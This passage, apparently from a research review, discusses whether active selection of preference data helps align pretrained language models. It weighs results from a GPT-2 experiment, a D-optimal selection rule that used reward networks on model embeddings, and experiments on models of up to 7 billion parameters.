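They also suggest that active selection helps modern pretrained models little because alignment mostly adjusts the style of what these models can already do. The large early gain with GPT-2 fits this idea, although that experiment also had cleaner labels and a simpler task, which may explain the gain. The results of Shen and colleagues count against a general version of the idea, since their D-optimal rule kept its advantage with embeddings from models of 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters. But they trained only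 a small reward network on those embeddings, so the idea may still hold when the developer fine-tunes the language model itself. Oh and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and leave open whether much larger ones would behave the same way.
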